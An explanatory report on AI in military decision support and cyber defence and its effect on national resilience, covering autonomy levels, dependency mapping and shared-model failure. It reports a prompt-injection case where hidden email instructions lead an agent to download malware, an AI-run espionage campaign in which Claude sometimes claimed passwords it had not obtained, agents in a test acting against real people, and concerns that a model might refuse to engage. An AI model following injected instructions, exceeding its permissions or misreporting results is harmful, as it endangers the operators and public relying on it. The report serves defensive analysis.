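# AI in decision support and cyber defence: the risks and the effect on national cyber resilience

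## What AI is being connected to, and what resilience means

Armed forces, governments and the companies that run power grids, water plants and hospitals are connecting artificial intelligence to two kinds of computer system. Decision-support systems analyse information and offer assessments or recommendations to a person who decides, such as a military commander or a control-room operator. Cyber-defence systems monitor computer networks and detect, investigate or contain attacks, or repair the damage. Both kinds of system are older than the current wave of AI, but software can now do far more of the work, and its owners increasingly let it act without human approval. These connections may help a country withstand cyber attacks, but they may also introduce new kinds of failure.

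### Language models, agents and the machines they reach

Much of the recent interest comes from language models, which are programs that have learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to answer requests written in ordinary words. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies explain in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). This hardly matters when drafting an email, but it matters more to an operator who expects the same readings to bring the same advice. Large language models are the best-known form of what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most capable general-purpose models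 of the day are usually called "frontier AI".

By itself, a language model only produces text or other content. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, data sources, a memory and a set of permissions, so that it can plan and take a series of actions, often without approval of each step. If an employee asks how to deal with an infected computer, an agent with the right permissions can disconnect it rather than only describe how. The request can be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", an example from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four allied countries. The agent works out the steps, and some agents create further agents to handle parts of the job.

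Much of the AI in these settings is older and narrower than a language model. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water plant or the breakers in a power grid. According to CISA, the AI used close to that equipment is typically a predictive model that learns from sensor readings and spots, for example, a machine that will soon need maintenance. Language models are mostly used further away, in the business network, sometimes on data that staff have exported from the plant. This distance helps protect people, because a mistake in operational technology can injure them.

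### Systems that advise and systems that defend

A military decision-support system can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what may happen next, and recommend an action, though some systems do only one of these (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which helps headquarters staff to plan strikes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how it also passes firing orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. A civilian equivalent is the software that analyses readings from across a factory or power station and recommends adjustments to the operators. Both kinds of system are attractive for much the same reason. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commanders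 have to integrate a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions, and control-room operators can face similar pressure when something goes wrong.

Most cyber defence happens in a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's networks and responds to attacks. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) traces how the tools of these centres developed. Early tools gathered logs, the records that computers keep of logins and connections, and compared them with fixed rules. Later ones added playbooks, which are scripts that carry out a set response to a familiar event, such as blocking an internet address or isolating a machine. So software was already acting alone in some of these centres before language models arrived. A cyber-defence agent, an AI agent that does this kind of security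 work, chooses its own steps instead of following a script. This lets it deal with attacks that no playbook covers, but also makes its actions harder for its owner to predict.

AI agents already operate in the defence sector and in critical infrastructure, according to ASD's ACSC. On a military network, an agent might trace an unusual connection to a headquarters laptop and disconnect the laptop. The Record reports that Britain's planned Cyber Shield would pair agents that probe critical infrastructure for weaknesses with agents that defend it.

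### Four levels of authority

The same AI software can have very different amounts of power, depending on what its owner allows. It may provide information, recommend actions, act after approval, or act alone within limits.

Suppose someone uses an engineer's name and password to log in to a power company's systems at three in the morning, from a country where the engineer has never worked. The account gives access to internal documents and, in a few more steps, to the computers that operate substations.

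| Level of authority | What the AI does | What the analyst on duty does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Puts the login near the top of the night's alerts, with the time, the place and the account's usual pattern of use | Works out what it means and what to do about it |
| Recommends | Adds that someone has probably stolen the password, and advises suspending the account | Accepts or rejects the advice, and suspends the account by hand if need be |
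| Acts after approval | Prepares the suspension and waits; carries it out on a yes | Approves or refuses |
| Acts alone within limits | Suspends the account at once and reports the suspension | Reviews it afterwards and can reverse it |

The company sets the limits in the last row in advance. For example, it might allow the AI to suspend any single account for up to thirty minutes, but never to disconnect a substation computer. Specialists often call this bounded autonomy.

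The best level for the company depends on whether the person connecting is a thief or the engineer, but the AI has the same evidence and interprets it the same way in either case. If it is a thief, every minute the AI spends waiting for a busy analyst gives the thief more time to move towards the substations. If it is the engineer, on holiday and responding to a colleague's call for help with storm damage, an AI that only informs means the company has to make one telephone call, while an AI that acts alone locks out the person the company most needs.

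AI that only informs people can also cause harm. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a decision-support system does damage only when a person accepts its output and acts on it, but they add that ranking possible targets influences which ones the user looks at. If the AI at the power company had placed the login fortieth on the list, the analyst might never have reached it, even though nobody had overruled anything.

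Published scales of autonomy define their levels differently. Mohsin and colleagues use five levels, from manual work to full autonomy at Level 4, adapted from a standard for self-driving cars. *CAI Fluency* (2025) draws on the same standard but goes up to Level 5, which it treats as theoretical. A "Level 4" system is fully autonomous on the first scale but one level short of that on the second, which is a good reason to ask a supplier to describe the system's autonomy in words.

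Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy an AI should have on a given task:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two λs are weights. If both weights are one half, the task scores 0.8 for both complexity and risk, and the AI scores 0.5 for trust, then autonomy is 0.6. Sensibly, harder and riskier tasks get less autonomy, but when T is 1 the AI gets full autonomy however dangerous the task is. Trust depends on how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how uncertain it is, and a good record in normal conditions is weak evidence of how it will handle a rare and deliberate attack. A limit that applies regardless of trust, like the ban on disconnecting substations, guards against misplaced trust.

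How much authority an AI system has depends largely on its settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator must decide to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Anyone buying or approving an AI system needs to know which settings it has, which one is in force and who can change it. DIGIT reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to begin by working out how much autonomy an agent needs, as some agents need only make suggestions.

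### Resilience and security

Cyber security is the practice of protecting computer systems and the data on them from unauthorised access, interference and use. The British government defines an organisation as resilient if it can keep delivering its services and protecting its data despite attacks and breaches, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

National cyber resilience is a country's ability to keep its essential functions running during a cyber disruption and to restore them afterwards. Essential functions are services whose loss would endanger life, public order, the economy or the working of the state. The fullest recent definition comes from *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), written by an Estonian working group of officials, company specialists and academics. It adds that the state must maintain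 and restore these functions while preserving "legal accountability, public trust and coalition interoperability", the last meaning the ability to work with allies. A government that kept the electricity running by letting software shut down private networks with no legal basis would not meet this definition.

Security and resilience do not always go together. In 2017 Estonia suspended the digital certificates on some 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. This was a serious security failure, but Raieste and colleagues write that the country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove who they were. Conversely, a well-protected organisation can lack resilience because it depends on outside systems or services. POST records that Britain's National Health Service postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 elective procedures after an attack on a supplier in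 June 2024.

That second case shows why national resilience depends on more than the resilience of each organisation. A country can cope with losing one payment company for a day if the others keep working, but it may not cope if they all rely on the same supplier and that supplier goes down.

### Five routes from AI to resilience

AI can change a country's resilience by affecting how often attacks succeed, how quickly defenders notice them, how far the damage spreads, how good decisions are under pressure, and how fast service returns. It can improve or worsen each of these, and sometimes the same feature does both.

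AI can help an organisation find flaws in its own software before attackers do, so that fewer attacks succeed. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes hardening systems among the main ways defenders can use AI. But attackers can also target the AI itself. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that monitors incoming email. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the agent follows them and downloads malware. This is called prompt injection, and every extra tool or data source connected to the agent gives attackers another place to try it.

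AI is attractive for detecting attacks because no team can read every log. Software that has learned what normal traffic looks like can pick out an unusual login, such as one at three in the morning, from thousands of ordinary ones. It can also raise so many false alarms that it distracts operators and leads them to make errors, a danger that CISA lists for industrial plants. Worse, an intruder who takes over a trusted agent works under that agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and the intrusion is discovered late.

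How far the damage spreads depends a good deal on the agent's permissions. An agent that can isolate any machine on the network may confine an intrusion to one office, but an intruder who controls the agent can use the same permission to cut off machines in every office. The damage spreads further if other agents accept the compromised agent's output without checking. At the national scale, another danger is common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component. If most of a country's grid operators relied on one AI model, a fault in it could affect all of them on the same day.

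An AI that condenses several hundred alerts into a page, with a suggested response, may give the people in charge time to think, but the page may be wrong. CSET warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. People under stress are also prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

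Restoring service is often slow because the systems are old and nobody remembers how they work. Raieste and colleagues argue that AI now cuts the time needed to modernise such systems, including reading undocumented code and testing fixes, from years to months. The same abilities ought to help after an attack. But CISA points out that staff take longer to find a fault when they cannot tell why a model produced its output. Operators who rely on AI may also lose the skill of running the equipment by hand, which they need when the AI has stopped working too.

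A measure that improves resilience by one route can reduce it by another. Cutting a hospital off from the network stops an infection from spreading but also keeps the hospital from using its records. If the alarm was false, the defence itself has caused the disruption an attacker would have wanted. Raieste and colleagues see a basic asymmetry: an attacker loses almost nothing from a failed attempt, while a defender's false alarm can isolate a hospital or freeze a payment system.

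An AI that prevents intrusions can still leave total downtime unchanged if recovery becomes slower. Suppose a grid operator suffers two successful intrusions a year, and each puts part of the network out of service for ten hours. It installs an AI that prevents one of the two. Over the years its engineers get out of practice, and the remaining intrusion takes twenty hours to fix. The operator has half as many intrusions, but the outages still total twenty hours a year. A hospital with twelve hours of backup fuel is worse off, because it could get through a ten-hour outage but not a twenty-hour one.

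## Finding the functions that must not fail and the AI they depend on

Anyone deciding whether to connect AI to an important system needs to know what would stop working if the AI stopped. That means listing the essential functions and then tracing every AI model, data source, cloud service and supplier each one depends on.

Listing the functions that must not fail is usually easier than tracing the AI they depend on. Suppose an ambulance service buys dispatch software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The software sends each call to a language model for a summary, the model runs on a cloud company's computers, and the cloud company relies on another firm to check logins. The ambulance service has a contract only with the software firm. If the login checks fail, the summaries stop, and nobody in the dispatch room knows whom to call.

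### The Minimum Viable State

No government can defend every system to the highest standard. Raieste and colleagues want the state to fix in law a short, capped list of functions that it cannot lose for even an hour, which they call the Minimum Viable State. A function belongs on the list only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten life, public order, constitutional government, the state's authority, the settlement of payments or trust across the whole country. It must also have no acceptable degraded mode, which means it cannot acceptably continue in a slower or reduced form. Political importance alone does not qualify a function for the list, and all other functions go into one of two lower tiers.

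| Tier | Examples | How long the country can cope without it | What the tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population registers, grid and water control, emergency lines, central-bank settlement | Minutes | Continuous independent audit and a rehearsed fallback |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, customs, ports, most of what large banks do | Hours to days | Legal security duties, audits, published recovery targets |
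| Wider economy | Small firms, local-government back offices | Longer, within limits | A basic level of security, enforced through procurement, insurance and consumer law |

Some of the group's examples fit the test badly. The group puts property registers in the top tier, but most countries could manage for an afternoon without registering property sales. Secret changes to a register would be far worse than an outage, and a limit on minutes of downtime does not cover them.

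The government chooses how each top-tier function will be supplied. It can run the function itself, regulate a domestic company, share the supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially with the right to inspect and to end the contract. Officials then keep an up-to-date register of each function's dependencies, who supplies them, where those suppliers are based, and what the country would fall back on if the supply failed. For frontier AI, Raieste and colleagues regard the custom systems around a model, more than the model itself, as the strategic asset.

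Choosing these functions is the first of six policies in the Estonian doctrine, and the rest build on it. The government then hardens the shared services that give the chosen functions their legal force, such as digital identity, signatures and official registers. It sets minimum security rules for every regulated organisation, so that attackers cannot easily get in through a neglected system, and lets a regulator suspend an unsafe top-tier system. It gives defenders a live map of the country's systems and advance legal authority to act quickly. It trains professionals, reservists and citizens as a single workforce. Finally, it promptly tells the public what has gone wrong, because the group thinks that attackers' main aim is often to make a government look incapable.

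Raieste and colleagues warn that attackers will look first for the gaps between these policies. A well-defended payment system can still fail through a small supplier with poor security, and a government that says nothing for two days can be damaged even if the repair is quick. They support their case with argument and Estonian experience, but do not compare countries that rank their functions this way with countries that do not. Because a map of what a country depends on would be very useful to an attacker, they propose protecting the map itself as a top-tier service.

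### Adding AI to a bank's service map

British banks already keep a map of this kind. Their regulators require them to identify their important business services, set an "impact tolerance" (the maximum tolerable disruption) for each, map what each service depends on, and show that they could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible crisis. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes extending these maps and limits to AI. The gap arises because banks often give AI to a separate team, which checks whether it is accurate, fair and well documented. An AI system can pass all those checks even if a payment service would stop without it.

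The method has five steps. One of Shelby's examples, a bank that uses a machine-learning model to monitor payments for suspicious activity, shows how they work.

The bank begins by adding the model to its map of the payments service. AI is easy to miss at this step because it often arrives inside a purchased product, or a project team adds it to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the map.

The bank then rates the model on how critical it is to the service and how easily the bank could do without it. An AI is "substitutable" if the bank could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if staff or simpler software could take over within the impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. AI that is both critical and irreducible goes into Tier 1, which Shelby calls the danger zone. The model is degradable and goes into Tier 2 if the bank kept the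 old software that checked payments against fixed rules, but it goes into Tier 1 if the bank scrapped that software. Less critical AI goes into Tier 3 if it is irreducible and Tier 4 if it is easy to replace. The main worry with Tier 3 is that people gradually come to rely on the AI for more important work.

Next, the bank sets a limit on wrong answers as well as on downtime. A model can keep replying on time while its answers get worse, perhaps because customers' habits have changed or the supplier has altered the model. Ordinary monitoring would not detect this. To catch it, the bank might test the model on a hundred known cases of fraud every day and treat it as having failed if it misses more than five.

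The fourth step is to check that the fallback is real, with trained staff who have practised using it. Shelby gives the example of a bank's customer-service chatbot backed by a staffed call centre. If the bank cuts the call centre to save money, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1 even though the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

Finally, the bank adds up its dependence on each provider. One company's model might power the chatbot, several office tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. Losing all of these at once could be a crisis, though losing any one might be only a nuisance.

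The method is sensible and takes little extra work for a firm that already has the map, but a water company that has never made one would have to start from the beginning. Shelby's examples are invented, so there is no evidence yet of how well the method works in practice, and the ratings depend on judgement. The limit on wrong answers is harder to enforce when the bank uses the model over the internet, because the supplier can change the version without notice.

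### Component lists and the AI that escapes them

An operator can trace its suppliers only if it knows what is inside the products it buys. For ordinary software, the usual tool is a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) gives guidance on what the list should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published additional entries for AI, in work led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Italy's cyber security agency.

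The seven groups of additional entries cover the list itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For the ambulance service's dispatch software, they would show that call data goes to an outside model and give that model's name, version and producer. They would also name any earlier model it was based on, because two products with different names may be adaptations of the same model and share its faults.

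The list should also include the model's hash, a short code that is calculated from the model's file and changes if anyone alters the file. A customer that uses a model over the internet has no file to calculate the hash from, so the G7 group wants the entry marked "unknown". The list therefore gives the least information about these models, which suppliers can change most easily.

The guidance is voluntary. The group decided not to include a separate entry for the AI's level of autonomy, although it recognised that this would help in judging the damage from a compromise. As a result, an AI that only advises engineers and one that can disconnect a substation could have very similar lists. The group also accepts that a list is of little use unless the operator connects it to tools that check the components for known flaws. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research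 on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, finds that the tools for making AI component lists are still immature, and that knowing where a component came from does not prove that it will behave safely.

Component lists don't cover "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or without any record. An engineer who pastes a fault log into a public chatbot has not bought or installed anything, so no supplier has provided a component list. The log may reveal how the plant works, and colleagues may come to depend on a tool that appears in nobody's plans. Raieste and colleagues want approved tools to replace unapproved ones, and they want software to keep the national map up to date using network traffic. Monitoring traffic would catch some shadow AI, but not chatbot use on the engineer's personal phone. Asking staff what they use, with a promise not to punish them, might find more.

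### When many operators share one model

A bank can work out how much it depends on a provider, but it cannot see how many other banks depend on the same one. This matters because a failure at a shared provider could disrupt many banks at once (common-mode failure).

Suppose five grid operators each lose their AI 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year. If their systems fail independently, the chance that all five are down at a given moment is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If they all use one model and always lose it together, the chance is 2%.

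| | Five independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of operators without their AI | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is without it | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance that all five are without it | About 3 in a billion | 2% |

The average is the same either way, so no operator could tell from its own records whether the five share a model. Sharing one even reduces how often at least one operator is affected, from 9.6% of the time to 2%. But if only one operator loses its AI, the other four can lend it engineers, which they cannot do when all five lose it at once.

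Real systems are likely to fall in between. Suppose the operators buy five different models but run them all with the same cloud company, whose failures cause a quarter of each operator's downtime. All five would be down together about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, compared with a tenth of a second a year if their systems were independent. Buying from different suppliers therefore protects operators much less if those suppliers depend on the same company further down the supply chain, so the tracing has to go beyond the first contract.

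There is little evidence about how much real operators have in common. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, only 23 dealt with how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities to attack and defend.

A large common-mode failure hit security software on 19 July 2024, although AI did not cause it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intruders. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, where it can monitor everything the computer does, but where a mistake can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's investigation, the update made Falcon try to read a twenty-first piece of data when there were only twenty. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines but included many at airlines, hospitals and broadcasters. CrowdStrike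 withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

An ordinary programming error that testing had missed caused the CrowdStrike outage, so the outage is not evidence of how often AI fails. It is relevant to cyber-defence agents because they too need deep access to every computer they can isolate or repair, and a supplier may update every copy at once. The CrowdStrike crashes were obvious, but an agent that began to misjudge which logins were hostile might do so for weeks before anyone noticed.

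### When the customer has to remove a supplier

An organisation can also lose an AI that is working normally. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered the removal of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, which it had used since 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites press reports that at the time of the dispute Claude was in use in the Maven system during the war with Iran.

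The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not safe for either purpose. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the company that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

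On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Three days later his department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

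Anthropic challenged the orders in two courts and won in one. On 27 August the California court ruled that the President's directive, the ban on contractors and the designation under one of the laws were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. The department can therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), but the wider bans have not survived. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed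 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

The two courts also differed on how much control a supplier keeps over a model it has delivered. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system, and could enforce its terms only by contract. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the appeals court majority's view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The California court had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly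 to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

These findings are compatible, because a supplier may be unable to switch off the version a customer already has but still train the next version to refuse more requests. The customer can guard against added refusals by keeping the old version until it has tested the new one.

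Whichever court is right, only ten days passed between Hegseth's ultimatum and the removal order. The department then allowed up to 180 days for the removal, which suggests how hard it is to take out an AI once other systems depend on it. Contractors also have to look for indirect uses of Claude in their work, and a component list would help them find these.

Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. Their developers publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot withdraw that copy, but a government can ban it. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two US House committees want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They say American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and that removing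 them later would take years. A company that chose such a model to avoid depending on a supplier could face the same removal problem as the Pentagon.

### One supplier or several

Using several suppliers protects against common-mode failure and the sudden loss of any one of them. But it costs more, and staff must secure, test and understand each additional system.

Using several AI suppliers instead of one can make a serious breach more likely. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being hacked each year, and that an intruder who hacks a supplier can get into its customers' networks. If the five grid operators share a supplier, there is a 5% chance that an intruder reaches all of them. If each uses a different supplier, there is a 23% chance that an intruder reaches at least one. That higher chance is worth accepting if the operators' networks are separate, because each breach stays within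 one company. But if an intruder can move from any operator to the others, having five suppliers makes a national breach more than four times as likely.

Raieste and colleagues oppose spreading trust across many weaker identity and signature systems, and would rather spend heavily on a few strong shared ones. But after Estonia's trouble with its identity cards in 2017, they also want several ways of proving identity to run side by side on different technology.

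For a single organisation, Shelby recommends connecting software to AI through a common interface, so that the organisation can change providers without rebuilding everything. It then has to do without features that only one provider offers, which may be the reason it chose that provider. It also needs to test the replacement before switching, because two models can give different answers to the same question.

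It is often cheaper to vary suppliers between organisations than within them. If two neighbouring hospitals choose different AI suppliers, each still has only one system to run, and one can take the other's patients if its AI fails. But neither hospital has much reason to consider the other's choice, and both may sensibly pick the same product because it is the best. Only someone who can see the whole sector can spot the problem. British law allows the Treasury to designate companies whose failure would threaten the financial system as "critical third parties", which puts them under the regulators' supervision. Shelby reports that commentators expect large AI and cloud providers to be designated. Hospitals and power grids would need a similar authority, with access to the register of what each of them uses.

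A fallback that does not use AI is sometimes better protection than a second AI supplier. The bank's old rule-based software and a paper list of telephone numbers, for example, do not depend on a model that others also use. If staff can do the work safely without AI for longer than any likely outage, a second supplier may not be worth the money.

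## Estimating whether AI speeds up attack more than repair

A register of dependencies shows what an attack could stop, but anyone deciding whether to connect AI to a system also needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed. AI can raise or lower that likelihood, because attackers use it to find and exploit software flaws while defenders use it to find and fix them. The net effect differs between kinds of system, largely because some organisations can install a fix within days and others take half a year.

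### How AI changes an attacker's work

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect AI agents to change cyberattacks in four ways. Agents could shorten the months it takes to prepare an operation against a well-defended target. They could pursue thousands of targets at once, whereas a human team can manage only a few intrusions. Criminals could carry out operations that once needed a state's resources. Finally, an agent can try something else when a defence blocks it, whereas ordinary malicious software behaves the same way on every computer, so one fix can stop it everywhere.

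Speed matters most after somebody announces a flaw. The announcement usually comes with a patch, a correction that users have to install, and attackers race to exploit the flaw on machines still without the patch. The patch can help them, because it shows which part of the software was wrong. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in an earlier forecast, put the time between a flaw's discovery and its use at days and warned that AI could cut it to hours.

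The best-known attack run largely by AI is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work.

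Some security researchers disputed that estimate. Ars Technica reported that they doubted the attackers had got so much more out of the model than anyone else could, and critics complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to check it. Anthropic's own report also qualified the claim by noting that people approved the main steps, only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that such false claims are becoming rarer. They cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers now receive more reports of genuine flaws than before AI.

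The exact percentage of the work that AI does matters because it determines how many targets one team can attack. Suppose an intrusion takes a human team 100 hours. If AI does 80% of the work, the team spends 20 hours on each target and can attack five times as many in the same time. At 90% it can attack ten times as many, but at 50% only twice as many. Any hours the team spends checking the AI's work for mistakes reduce the gain.

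By autumn 2026 attackers no longer needed a state sponsor to do this. Several free AI tools can now carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses, and criminals have adopted these tools. Since September the NCSC has recorded several incidents involving them, some of which disrupted the victims' operations, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has found the tools running on 8,105 computers, some of which presumably belong to legitimate testers.

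### What the models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these abilities on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Models have broken into all three of its best-known ranges since April 2026.

| Range | What it simulates | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
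| Cooling Tower | A network that includes operational technology | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger defences | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Cooling Tower is the range most relevant to power and water companies. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete it, but this was weak evidence that industrial equipment was safe because, as AISI pointed out, the model got stuck in the office part of the network. A later version completed the range.

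Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that its builders planted a route for the model to find in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the builders spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

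Several features of the test made the models' job easier. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work, and one of the Windows protections was off for technical reasons. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the set-up also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login. AISI kept the test disconnected from the internet throughout, which was sensible because agents in one of its July tests had acted against real people and organisations, as its *Incident Report* describes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows that it is reliable on this network but is much weaker evidence of how it would do on a different one.

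The biggest difference from a real attack is that the network had no analysts to investigate alerts, only automatic protection on each computer. Analysts could stop an intruder at any of the many steps in an attack. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If each one had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack, the intruder would succeed 19% of the time. Raising that chance to 10% would cut the success rate to 3%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which they are not in a real attack, since an agent that has avoided one alarm may know how to avoid the next. Even so, modest improvements in detection can greatly reduce an intruder's chance of success.

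The testing company Irregular did measure the ability to escape detection in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was 52%, barely up from 51%. It also failed against fully hardened targets. Later models may be better at evasion, but for now this is a reason to spend money on detection as well as patching.

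Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, concludes from Zero Energy that it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He does not think Zero Energy proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

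Developers' safeguards stop some misuse of the leading models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it without the developer being able to monitor its use. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. Russian hackers already adapt and retrain open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

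### What defenders gain

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations instead of releasing it publicly, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had anything similar. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in Firefox 148.

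The two counts come from different versions of the browser, and they do not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the wider public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

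If Epoch AI is right, the newest ability in Mythos was building working exploits, which is the ability attackers need most. Attackers can't use a flaw until somebody has built an exploit for it. Defenders can repair many flaws without one, though a working exploit does show them which of several hundred flaws to fix first.

Other models have also improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* describes tests of 50 models by the security company Forescout. In 2026 all of them managed basic research into flaws, and half built working exploits. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed at the research and 93% had failed to build an exploit. Forescout also found four previously unknown flaws in a widely used networking program, including one in code that its own staff had checked by hand.

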